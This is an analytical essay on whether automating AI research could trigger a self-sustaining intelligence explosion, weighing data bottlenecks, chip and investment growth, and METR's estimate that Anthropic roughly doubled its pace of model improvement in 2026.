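The obvious reply is that the robot grows, and Cunningham and Shetty model this by making its height in each generation depend on how many apples people and robots have picked so far. Suppose that every ten apples make the robot tall enough to reach one more branch. If that branch holds more than ten apples, the robot can reach more than one further branch next time, and growth sustains itself. If it holds fewer, the robot needs help from people to keep growing. For AI progress to sustain itself, the improvements that AI finds after one doubling of its time horizon must more than double the next generation's horizon.

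The outcome therefore depends on how many improvements lie just beyond AI's current reach, which nobody knows. If there are few, AI's self-improvement could stall for years, or people could make enough of the harder improvements themselves to keep it going. In practice, Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to look fairly smooth, because companies release models often and each human discovery gives agents more to improve.

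METR's results show that AI models are getting better at research. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress on NanoGPT, but their gains vanished when METR repeated the measurements. The later GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The Decoder notes that METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, so the low horizons are weak evidence about the models available by the end of 2026. METR also says the horizon measure will stop working if AI's returns no longer diminish faster than people's, because there would then be no budget at which people overtake AI. If that happened throughout AI research, it would count as automated research by many definitions.

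Chan and colleagues argue that an explosion could happen even if some tasks are hard to automate, as long as AI keeps taking over research work fast enough. They cite Davidson and others, who find that this is possible in principle when AI automates research on both software and hardware. They also mention tentative extrapolations in which AI can complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. But they acknowledge that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks will slow progress.

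Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, raised research productivity by 15%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on this index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported a roughly fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. Even if that figure is accurate, it amounts to only about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the reported gain is very likely too high.

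However, 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful for research. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each point would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is probably growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

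## Data and feedback from the real world

AI can take over the remaining research tasks only if it can learn them, and today's AI needs a lot of data to learn anything. Pretraining needs existing text, and reinforcement learning needs practice tasks and a way to score each attempt. Neither method can teach a skill that has no examples and no way to score attempts.

In some fields, AI developers can easily get both data and feedback without contact with the outside world. Checking a mathematical answer is usually easier than finding it, so a laboratory can have AI write many problems, keep the ones whose answers check out, and train the next model on them. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself.

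Other work produces results slowly. According to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026), an article on the news site Transformer, AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing. Results that arrive quickly can also mislead. The American software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, according to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. An AI system that improved itself inside a data centre could make the same kind of mistake, with no real-world results to reveal it.

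### How much past progress came from data

Estimates of r, the return to research, usually count every efficiency gain that more compute can't explain as algorithmic progress. Epoch AI notes that this includes gains from better data, so the term is somewhat misleading. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argued that data explains a large part of these gains. Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has almost the same design and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, yet performs far better. Millidge attributed nearly all of the difference to data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on vast amounts of artificial maths, code and multiple-choice questions that resembled the tests.

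Much of the newer data comes from paid experts. AI companies hire doctors and scientists to write questions with worked answers, and commission replicas of websites such as Airbnb for agents to practise on. Millidge saw this as a reason to expect human-level AI slightly later, because a system that needs so much hand-made practice still lacks something essential about learning. But Millidge also called the evidence "theoretically just vibes" and proposed a test that would train old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same compute.

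In 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website published a similar experiment, *pretraining progress is mostly data*. The team took one public model design and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models using combinations of the two. Better data cut the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, while better designs cut it 3.7-fold.

The two gains overlap, though. Together they raised efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, much less than the 44-fold that multiplying them would give. Measured in doublings, data therefore accounts for about half to nine tenths of the combined gain, depending on which improvement comes first.

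All the runs used 10^19 operations or fewer, a scale at which some of the best model designs show little of their advantage. Careful filtering may also help large models less, because they have the capacity to learn from mediocre text. The experiment covers only pretraining, while many recent gains came from reinforcement learning. Millidge's claim now has good support for small pretraining runs, but it remains uncertain at the frontier.

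If the claim is right, it could make a software intelligence explosion less likely. If data provided half the doublings in efficiency and these gains then stopped, Ho and Whitfill's r for language models would fall from 1.89 to about 0.95, just below the threshold. A complete stop is unlikely, since automated researchers could test many ways of selecting text, as Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to Patel's team. But most of the text collections in the experiment were selected from the same web scrape, and there is a limit to how much better selection can help.

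### Work that leaves no usable record

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance research institute GovAI, makes a more fundamental objection in *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* (2026). He argues that AI gets good at what it practises and that it has nothing to practise on for most jobs. Code on the internet is programmers' actual work, but the written record of most other work consists of descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. A more efficient learner wouldn't help if the relevant data didn't exist.

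Reed doubts that simulations could replace real-world feedback, because their builders would already have to know what customers or voters want. Automatic scores are also unreliable. On SWE-Bench, a popular programming test, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Reed therefore expects that AI will have to be deployed throughout the economy before it becomes superhuman at most work.

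This argument mainly concerns abilities outside AI research, but Reed told Transformer that data would also slow the automation of AI research. Much of what researchers know about judging ideas or running huge computing clusters is not written down. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, Reed would expect months of recording, a failed first attempt and further delays, adding up to years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for frontier laboratories, says that building these environments depends on scarce experts and that rushing produces "slop". McIntyre describes present methods from direct experience, while Reed's estimate of several years is a guess about future methods.

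### Davidson's reply

In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson grants that a shortage of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, because plenty of code is available but little material demonstrates research taste. But he argues that once AI can do the research, a lack of data would slow a software intelligence explosion without stopping it from accelerating.

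Davidson first replies that forecasts of an explosion don't assume that the amount of data keeps growing, because they extrapolate ways of getting the same capability from less compute and less data. Researchers can also reuse the same data in every experiment. These points are sound, but they don't cover gains that came from improving the data.

Davidson agrees that better data may be harder to obtain once AI surpasses the best people. Laboratories can now pay experts to demonstrate their skills. Later, AI would have to create better examples than any that exist, perhaps by thinking about each problem for a long time and then training on the result. He expects this to lengthen every step of the explosion by a similar proportion. For example, if each step took 50% longer, successive steps of 8, 4, 2 and 1 months would become 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, so progress would still accelerate.

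That conclusion requires the slowdown to stay roughly constant, and nobody has measured whether it does. If it instead doubled with each step, from 1.5-fold to 3-fold, 6-fold and 12-fold, every step would take twelve months and progress would not accelerate. Davidson has some evidence that the effect is small. Reinforcement learning already produces some data that is better than human quality, and in many areas data quality has been approaching the level of top experts. He thinks it plausible, though not established, that progress in those areas hasn't slowed.

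New inventions bring another problem, which Davidson calls a paradigm tax. Today's models learned about the Transformer design from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs. If AI invented a replacement, no such material would exist, and AI might become worse than people at using its own invention. AI could write the missing material, but models often learn less from purely AI-written text than from a mixture that includes human writing. Davidson expects better learning methods to solve the problem eventually. He would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long, but this is a judgement rather than a calculation.

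To learn other kinds of work, AI would then need a method that requires little data. Davidson expects automated researchers to find one, since people show that learning from little data is possible. But he admits that it is unclear how much more data-efficient language model training has become so far.

He has better evidence that such a method would work outside the data centre. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method produced networks that mastered both games. The Transformer, designed for text, also works for images, sound and robot control. But in these cases developers had abundant data or a perfect way to score attempts in the new field. The examples show that a learning method can transfer to a new field, but not that it will need little data there.

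Finally, someone would have to collect the real-world data. Davidson calculates that if a thousand people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. But four months of recordings can't show how a decision turned out ten years later. Companies might also refuse to share data that gives them a competitive advantage. Davidson thinks high payments or exclusive contracts would persuade enough of them, and guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. So he and Reed agree that AI needs real-world data, and disagree mostly about how much and how long it would take to gather.

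### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI research might accelerate even if Reed is right about the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which produce value in the wider world. In their model, algorithmic efficiency keeps accelerating without growth in other inputs if:

d + n > 1

Here d is the percentage by which the rate of improvement changes when efficiency rises by 1% and AI's capabilities stay the same. The second term, n, is the additional change that comes from better narrow capabilities. Broad capabilities don't appear at all, because the loop doesn't need them. For broad capabilities to accelerate too, the condition is:

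d + n + p > 1

The new term, p, describes how the benefit to broad capabilities changes as efficiency rises. It is zero if each 1% gain in efficiency always improves broad capabilities by the same percentage, and negative if the improvement shrinks.

Suppose d + n is 1.3 and p is −0.5. Each time efficiency doubles, its growth rate rises by about 23%, but the growth rate of broad capabilities falls by about 13%. This could happen if larger models were enough to surpass people at improving algorithms, but a lack of data held back other practical skills. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration would still matter outside AI, since problems in software and mathematics also have answers that a computer can check.

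Their best guess is that p has been close to zero, because scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen steadily with the logarithm of training compute. But the tests behind this index may leave out the kinds of work where AI lacks data.

A narrow system might also close the gap itself. While trying to raise its benchmark scores, it could discover a method that learns from very few examples and keeps updating the model's weights during use. Davidson suggests that AI companies could look for such a method by developing one on coding and maths, then testing how quickly it learns very different digital tasks, such as specialised accounting software or the game *World of Warcraft*. A computer could then score data efficiency. Reed doubts that researchers could recognise a good general learner without a realistic set of problems. Tests on unfamiliar digital tasks would partly answer this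 objection, but they would not cover work whose results take years to appear.

### Verifiable and open-ended research

Finding such a method may itself require research that is hard to score. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take recursive self-improvement seriously but see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. In open-ended tasks, researchers also have to decide what would count as an answer and when to abandon an approach.

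Their main evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The team gave Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, six days to work on each, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had written the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

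The agents often proposed sensible ideas, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model credit unspent. During the work they consulted AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults as the human reviewers, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The team repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same problems.

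Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The team also did not test Opus 5 or Fable 5, which it plans to use in later evaluations. The results are good evidence of a gap in the models it tested, but one round of tests can't show that the gap is growing. Kapoor and Narayanan expect automation to speed up narrow work, such as improving efficiency, without bringing broad self-improvement. They acknowledge in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that open-ended research may not be essential to recursive self-improvement.

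### What would tell the two sides apart

The most useful measurement would be how much real-world data AI needs to learn an unfamiliar job. Researchers could take a learning method developed only on scored digital tasks, apply it to recordings of the job, and measure how many hours of recordings it needs before the people who depend on the work accept the results. If Davidson is right, those hours should fall towards what a human trainee needs as AI research accelerates, whereas if Reed is right, they will barely fall even as scores on digital tasks keep rising.

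Repeating the open-ended evaluations with each new generation of models would test the research side of the disagreement. If reviewers' scores rise along with benchmark scores, the gap may be temporary. If benchmark scores rise sharply but reviewers keep rejecting the papers, a narrow acceleration becomes more likely.

Transformer reports that AI companies' spending on external data has risen to billions of dollars a year. This is cruder evidence, but it fits the sceptics' view slightly better, because much more data-efficient learning methods should reduce the data needed for each new skill. However, the companies may simply be teaching their models many more skills.

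## Growth in chips and investment

A shortage of computing power is most serious if the supply of chips is fixed, but the supply is growing quickly, and AI could speed up that growth. AI could design better chips, AI and robots could build more of them, and revenue from AI could pay for more. Each of these is a feedback loop, because the extra computing power helps to produce better AI. But each depends on factories or building sites, so it is slower than improving software.

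### Three routes to more computing power

Automating chip design means having AI do the research now done at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips; TSMC, which manufactures them; and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. Forethought expects a delay of many months before each new technology yields a useful stock of chips, because manufacturers have to fit it into their factories and then print the chips. By comparison, training a new frontier model takes about three months. AI will probably also learn chip research later than AI research, because much of the expertise passes from master to apprentice inside a few companies and new manufacturing methods need physical experiments. There is little public evidence so far that AI has made chips improve faster.

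Chip research has had high returns, as the history of Moore's law shows. But those returns came from more equipment as well as more thinking, so adding only AI researchers would achieve less. Forethought estimates a 65% chance that automated chip research would accelerate on its own, compared with about 50% for software.

In chip production, AI and robots would mine the materials, then build and run the factories. This loop has a delay of years because new chip factories take that long to build. In theory, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which already puts the loop at the threshold for acceleration, and any improvement in robot design would push it past that threshold. Forethought estimates an 80% chance of acceleration, or 90% if software, chip design and chip production all feed one another. These estimates exclude regulation and conflict, and they apply only once robots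 can do all the work, though robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI.

Better AI earns more money, which buys more chips, even if no one automates the chip industry. This is already happening. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the start of 2026 to more than $47 billion by May, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Companies can also spend before they earn the revenue, since investors lend against future sales. Construction takes longer. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which uses satellite images and permits, reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years. If chip factories are already at capacity, extra money mostly raises prices until someone builds new ones.

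### How weak loops can add up

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field of research makes other fields more productive. In this model, several feedback loops can together sustain acceleration even if each is too weak to do so alone.

For example, suppose that each doubling of cumulative software research brings 0.6 doublings of software efficiency, and that chip research has the same return. Because these returns are below one, progress slows down if AI improves only software. A doubling of research makes software 2^0.6, or 1.52, times as efficient, so the same chips can run 1.52 times as many AI researchers. But the next doubling takes twice as much research, so it takes 2 ÷ 1.52 = 1.32 times as long. The same happens if AI improves only chips.

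Suppose that AI researchers divide their time between the two fields. Each doubling of research in both fields multiplies the number of AI researchers by 1.52 × 1.52, or about 2.3. The next doubling takes 2 ÷ 2.3 = 0.87 times as long, so progress accelerates. In this simple case, progress accelerates if the sum of the two returns, here 1.2, exceeds one.

The full model also has an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Davidson and colleagues conclude that growth keeps accelerating if the technological and economic loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Their simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, reached a singularity within six years with software research fully automated and only 5% of the work automated in other sectors. Bottlenecks did not change the conclusion as long as task automation advanced quickly enough.

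I would be a mistake to treat six years as a forecast.

Ord showed that a singularity requires ever shorter generations, which chip factories make difficult. Models of this kind also assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. A paper from Epoch AI calls this assumption implausible because research can be split into only so many useful parallel tasks. Its author still thinks automation will probably produce a technological explosion.

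The strength of the economic loop is especially uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues apply the same framework to AI development and find that this requires five more quantities, including how much economic output rises when AI improves. They cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. The loop through AI companies' own revenue is clearly much stronger than the one through the whole economy, at least for now.

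### What steady growth in chips can do

The world's stock of AI chips is already growing exponentially. This growth speeds up progress, but it can't push a weak software loop over the threshold.

In Jones's law, the growth rate of efficiency is δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β), where C is the computing power that runs AI researchers and A is algorithmic efficiency. If r is below one, growth in A slows progress down, while growth in C speeds it up. When C grows at a constant rate, the two effects eventually balance, and efficiency settles at:

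growth rate of A = r ÷ (1 − r) × growth rate of C

If chips double every year and r is 0.5, efficiency will eventually double every year too. If the stock of chips were fixed, efficiency growth would fade towards zero. If r is 0.8 and chips double every year, efficiency will eventually double four times a year, which would be extraordinarily fast. In both cases with growing chips, the pace levels off. Progress may accelerate for a few years before then, which could easily look like the start of an explosion.

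If r is below one, acceleration can last only if the growth rate of the chip supply keeps rising. Reinvesting profits does not guarantee this. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) show in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* that capital reaches infinity in finite time only if doubling capital more than doubles the return. If the return only doubles, capital grows exponentially, at a constant rate.

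### How fast capacity is growing

The computing capacity the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the investment loop were already accelerating, this growth rate should be rising.

The leading laboratories have increased their computing power faster than the world total has grown by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Even then, OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15–20% of the AI computing power in operation. But if they started with 20% and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's tripled, they would have about 80% within five years, and could then hardly grow faster than the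 total.

### Whether the money will last

The big cloud companies' capital spending rose from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. S&P Global (2026) reports that analysts expect five of these companies to account for 52% of all capital spending in the S&P 500 by 2028, up from 30% in 2025.

The technology companies building AI infrastructure are running out of spare cash. Their infrastructure spending has been growing by about 70% a year and their cash from operations by about 23%, according to Epoch AI figures that The Decoder reported. On those trends, spending would exceed cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's cash left over after investment fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, according to The Next Web (2026).

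Companies can still borrow. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which announced the build-out when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Broadcom, which benefits from sales of the chips, agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors lent another $4.5 billion without that protection, but at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

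The Information takes the opposite view, that capital is now the main bottleneck. A gigawatt of data centre capacity can cost up to $50 billion, and meeting the demand McKinsey projects for 2030 could cost almost $7 trillion. For the leading laboratories in 2026, Epoch AI's view is better supported, because the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of the year, which suggests that buyers had money and chips were scarce. But the loans rely heavily on guarantees from companies like Google, whose parent, Alphabet, has had to raise $85 billion by selling shares.

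In the longer run, the size of the economy limits investment. AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading laboratories can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, fourfold yearly growth in their computing power would require this spending to more than double every year, even though chips keep getting cheaper. If spending doubled each year from 1% of output in 2027, it would reach 8% in 2030 and 32% in 2032. Cunningham and colleagues call this running out of GDP. Investment could avoid this limit only if AI made the economy itself grow much faster.

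Analysts expect a slowdown well before that. According to Vanguard, the consensus is that spending will level off at $1.1–1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. This forecast deserves some scepticism, since the consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion to $730 billion between January and July. If spending did level off, the capacity added each year would still grow 1.3-fold, rather than 2.5-fold, because chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. In the example with r at 0.5, growth in algorithmic efficiency would eventually slow to 1.3-fold a year as well.

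### Power, local opposition and physical limits

AI already uses tens of gigawatts of power, about as much as New York state. The power use of OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 two years later. Sites with a large grid connection and the necessary permits are scarce, so Anthropic used five projects in parallel to secure 1.43 gigawatts.

Local opposition makes such sites harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that it got at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years totalled $85 billion. That is less than a tenth of what the industry now spends in one year, so opposition has probably had only a small effect on total capacity so far.

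The laws of physics set a much more distant limit. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules, a minimum known as Landauer's limit. A data centre with a fixed power supply can therefore erase only a limited number of bits per second. Jafari and colleagues use this to derive conditions under which a cap on power rules out infinite growth, but they do not estimate how close today's systems are to the cap.

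Forethought estimates that chips could become about 100 times better within the current approach and about a million times better before reaching Landauer's limit. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might go further. Chip production could grow about 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth, and by another factor of a billion using all the sun's energy.

These limits leave room for an enormous explosion, but exponential growth could reach some of them soon. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year while its power capacity has tripled each year, so it gets about a third more computation from each watt every year. At that rate, a millionfold improvement in efficiency would take nearly 50 years. But if the world's AI power use tripled every year, it would grow 100,000-fold in less than 11 years. The size of the economy would limit investment long before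 then, unless AI had already transformed the economy.

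## How much AI speeds up AI research in 2026

The strength of the feedback loop depends on how much AI already speeds up the research used to build the next AI. The best public measurement comes from METR, which spent part of 2026 inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Most other evidence consists of AI companies' own figures and tests on small sets of research tasks.

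### METR's assessment of Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, with a team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

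The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that this index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR was able to include models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR dated these models by when most employees gained access, which is also when a model can start to help with research. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from the public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Including the internal models makes that much harder to argue and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

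The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other parts of the analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because Anthropic's models are less specialised for benchmarks than its competitors'.

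METR also relied on evidence that Anthropic did not let it publish, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Most of the team concluded that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and it reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions, saying the details could help other laboratories go faster.

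The process had other problems. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future. Outsiders have to take much of the estimate on trust, though none of these problems gives much reason to think it is biased in a particular direction.

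The result also covers only tasks with clear answers. Some of the benchmarks are nearly saturated, and the period before October 2025 may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. A doubling is a reasonable best guess, but the public data also fit a 1.4-fold acceleration.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR subjectively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. It thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025, and it confidently rules out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

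AI seems to help mostly by making experiments easier to run. A researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments that would have taken a day or two to program, but now try far more ideas. Working on its own, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

If researchers try more ideas, they need more compute to test them. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that Anthropic therefore had a strong incentive to increase its research compute in proportion to the help it got from AI, and that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

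software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of research labour and compute stays the same, progress becomes 1.46 times as fast. If the laboratory also doubles its research compute, progress becomes twice as fast, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain, measured in doublings. If the 80% that METR credits to AI were a joint effect of labour and compute in the same proportions, AI labour would account for about 44%.

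METR's finding about training compute does not show whether Anthropic's research compute grew faster after October 2025 than before, because laboratories use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. Steady growth at the old rate would already be part of the baseline. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) assumes that only labour has accelerated. If Tadepalli is right, that assumption is wrong, and a halt in the growth of chip supply would noticeably slow progress.

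Only the part of Anthropic's speedup that came from labour, rather than extra compute, is evidence for a software intelligence explosion, because such an explosion has to run on a fixed supply of chips. The extra compute can still fairly be credited to AI in an account of why Anthropic sped up, since the company bought it to make use of AI's work.

### How much faster researchers must be working

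If overall progress has doubled, AI must have sped up researchers' work by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

Capability depends on both algorithmic efficiency and training compute. If each used to contribute half of the progress and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it.

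Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the growth of experimental compute has not changed, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore estimates that labour must speed up roughly tenfold. She compares this to each researcher experiencing ten days for every calendar day, which is more useful than having ten colleagues.

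This figure is very sensitive to METR's estimate. If progress became only 1.4 times as fast, the same steps would give a speed-up in labour of about 2.6- to 3.2-fold, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. If research compute grew in proportion to labour, as Tadepalli suggests, the squaring step would be unnecessary, and a two- to threefold speed-up in labour would be enough to double progress.

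Davidson thinks the doubling rules out the strongest views about compute bottlenecks, on which extra labour hardly helps unless compute grows faster too. It rules out little else. In the constant-elasticity formula for research labour and experimental compute, with equal weights, a tenfold increase in labour makes algorithmic progress 3.2 times as fast if ρ is zero, 2.8 times if ρ is −0.2 and 2.4 times if ρ is −0.4. All three fit METR's rough estimate. Yet if ρ is zero, enough labour could make progress arbitrarily fast, while if ρ is −0.4, no amount of labour could make it more than 5.7 times as fast. Davidson agrees that compute bottlenecks could appear later, and considers this the most plausible version of the bottleneck argument.

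*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This could be important evidence against a low cap on acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the details.

### What the companies report

Anthropic's own estimates are close to METR's. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, however, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that it might plausibly have exceeded two overall. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's view that the public report understated the acceleration.

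Whether the figure is slightly below or slightly above two matters because of Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra, the policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic reaches it when capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and the cause is plausibly automation rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic stated in its stock market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Tadepalli's argument is relevant to the condition about causes, because the policy excludes gains from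 more research compute.

Staff surveys give much higher numbers. In informal Slack polls in October, answered with emoji reactions, Anthropic's employees reported that the best internal model made them on average about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treats this result as very loose evidence. An earlier survey, published in April with the Mythos Preview model, found a fourfold productivity gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks how the question was worded and how long people spent answering it. In May, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. METR's own survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4- to 2-fold.

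The 12-fold figure is surprisingly close to the result of Cotra's calculation, but the agreement provides only limited support. Her calculation could easily have given 3-fold or 15-fold, and people may be much faster at the tasks they hand to AI without being much faster at the whole job.

Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this overstates the gain in productivity. AI often writes longer code than a person would, and because writing code now takes less effort, people write programs that were not worth their time before.

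Three other results from Anthropic concern the quality of AI's work. 智东西's *即将IPO的大模型巨头，劝你暂停AI研究* (2026), a Chinese summary of the company's report, describes a test in which Claude has to make a piece of code run faster. Within a year, its speed-up rose from about 3-fold to about 52-fold. In a safety research project, Claude-based agents proposed hypotheses and ran all the experiments themselves. They closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. Anthropic also used real research records to compare decisions about what to do next. Its model's choice beat the human's 64% of the time, up from 50% for the models it released in 2025.

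The first two results come from tasks with a clear score, where AI is strongest. The comparison of decisions is more relevant to research taste, but choosing the next step within a project is easier than deciding which project to start. Anthropic selected and published all three results itself.

OpenAI reports that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. If it started at 0.1%, it would have reached 10%. Cunningham and colleagues take the rise as a sign that AI has become much more valuable for research, since OpenAI could have used those chips for experiments. This is reasonable, but the figure doesn't measure how much research the company got in return. A company that expects AI to become useful soon might also use a lot of compute in advance to learn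 how to work with it.

### Tests of research judgement

Outside tests can compare AI with people directly, though on far fewer problems. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) measured how well AI chooses experiments, using eight open-ended AI research tasks and 24 recruited experts. Either an expert or an AI model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent wrote the code and ran it. This separates research judgement from programming speed, which most other measurements combine.

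Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best expert attempt on each task, which is a stricter standard than the average attempt. AI's efficiency on these tasks had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, AI would have been roughly 0.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts nine months before Opus 5.5 reached this level.

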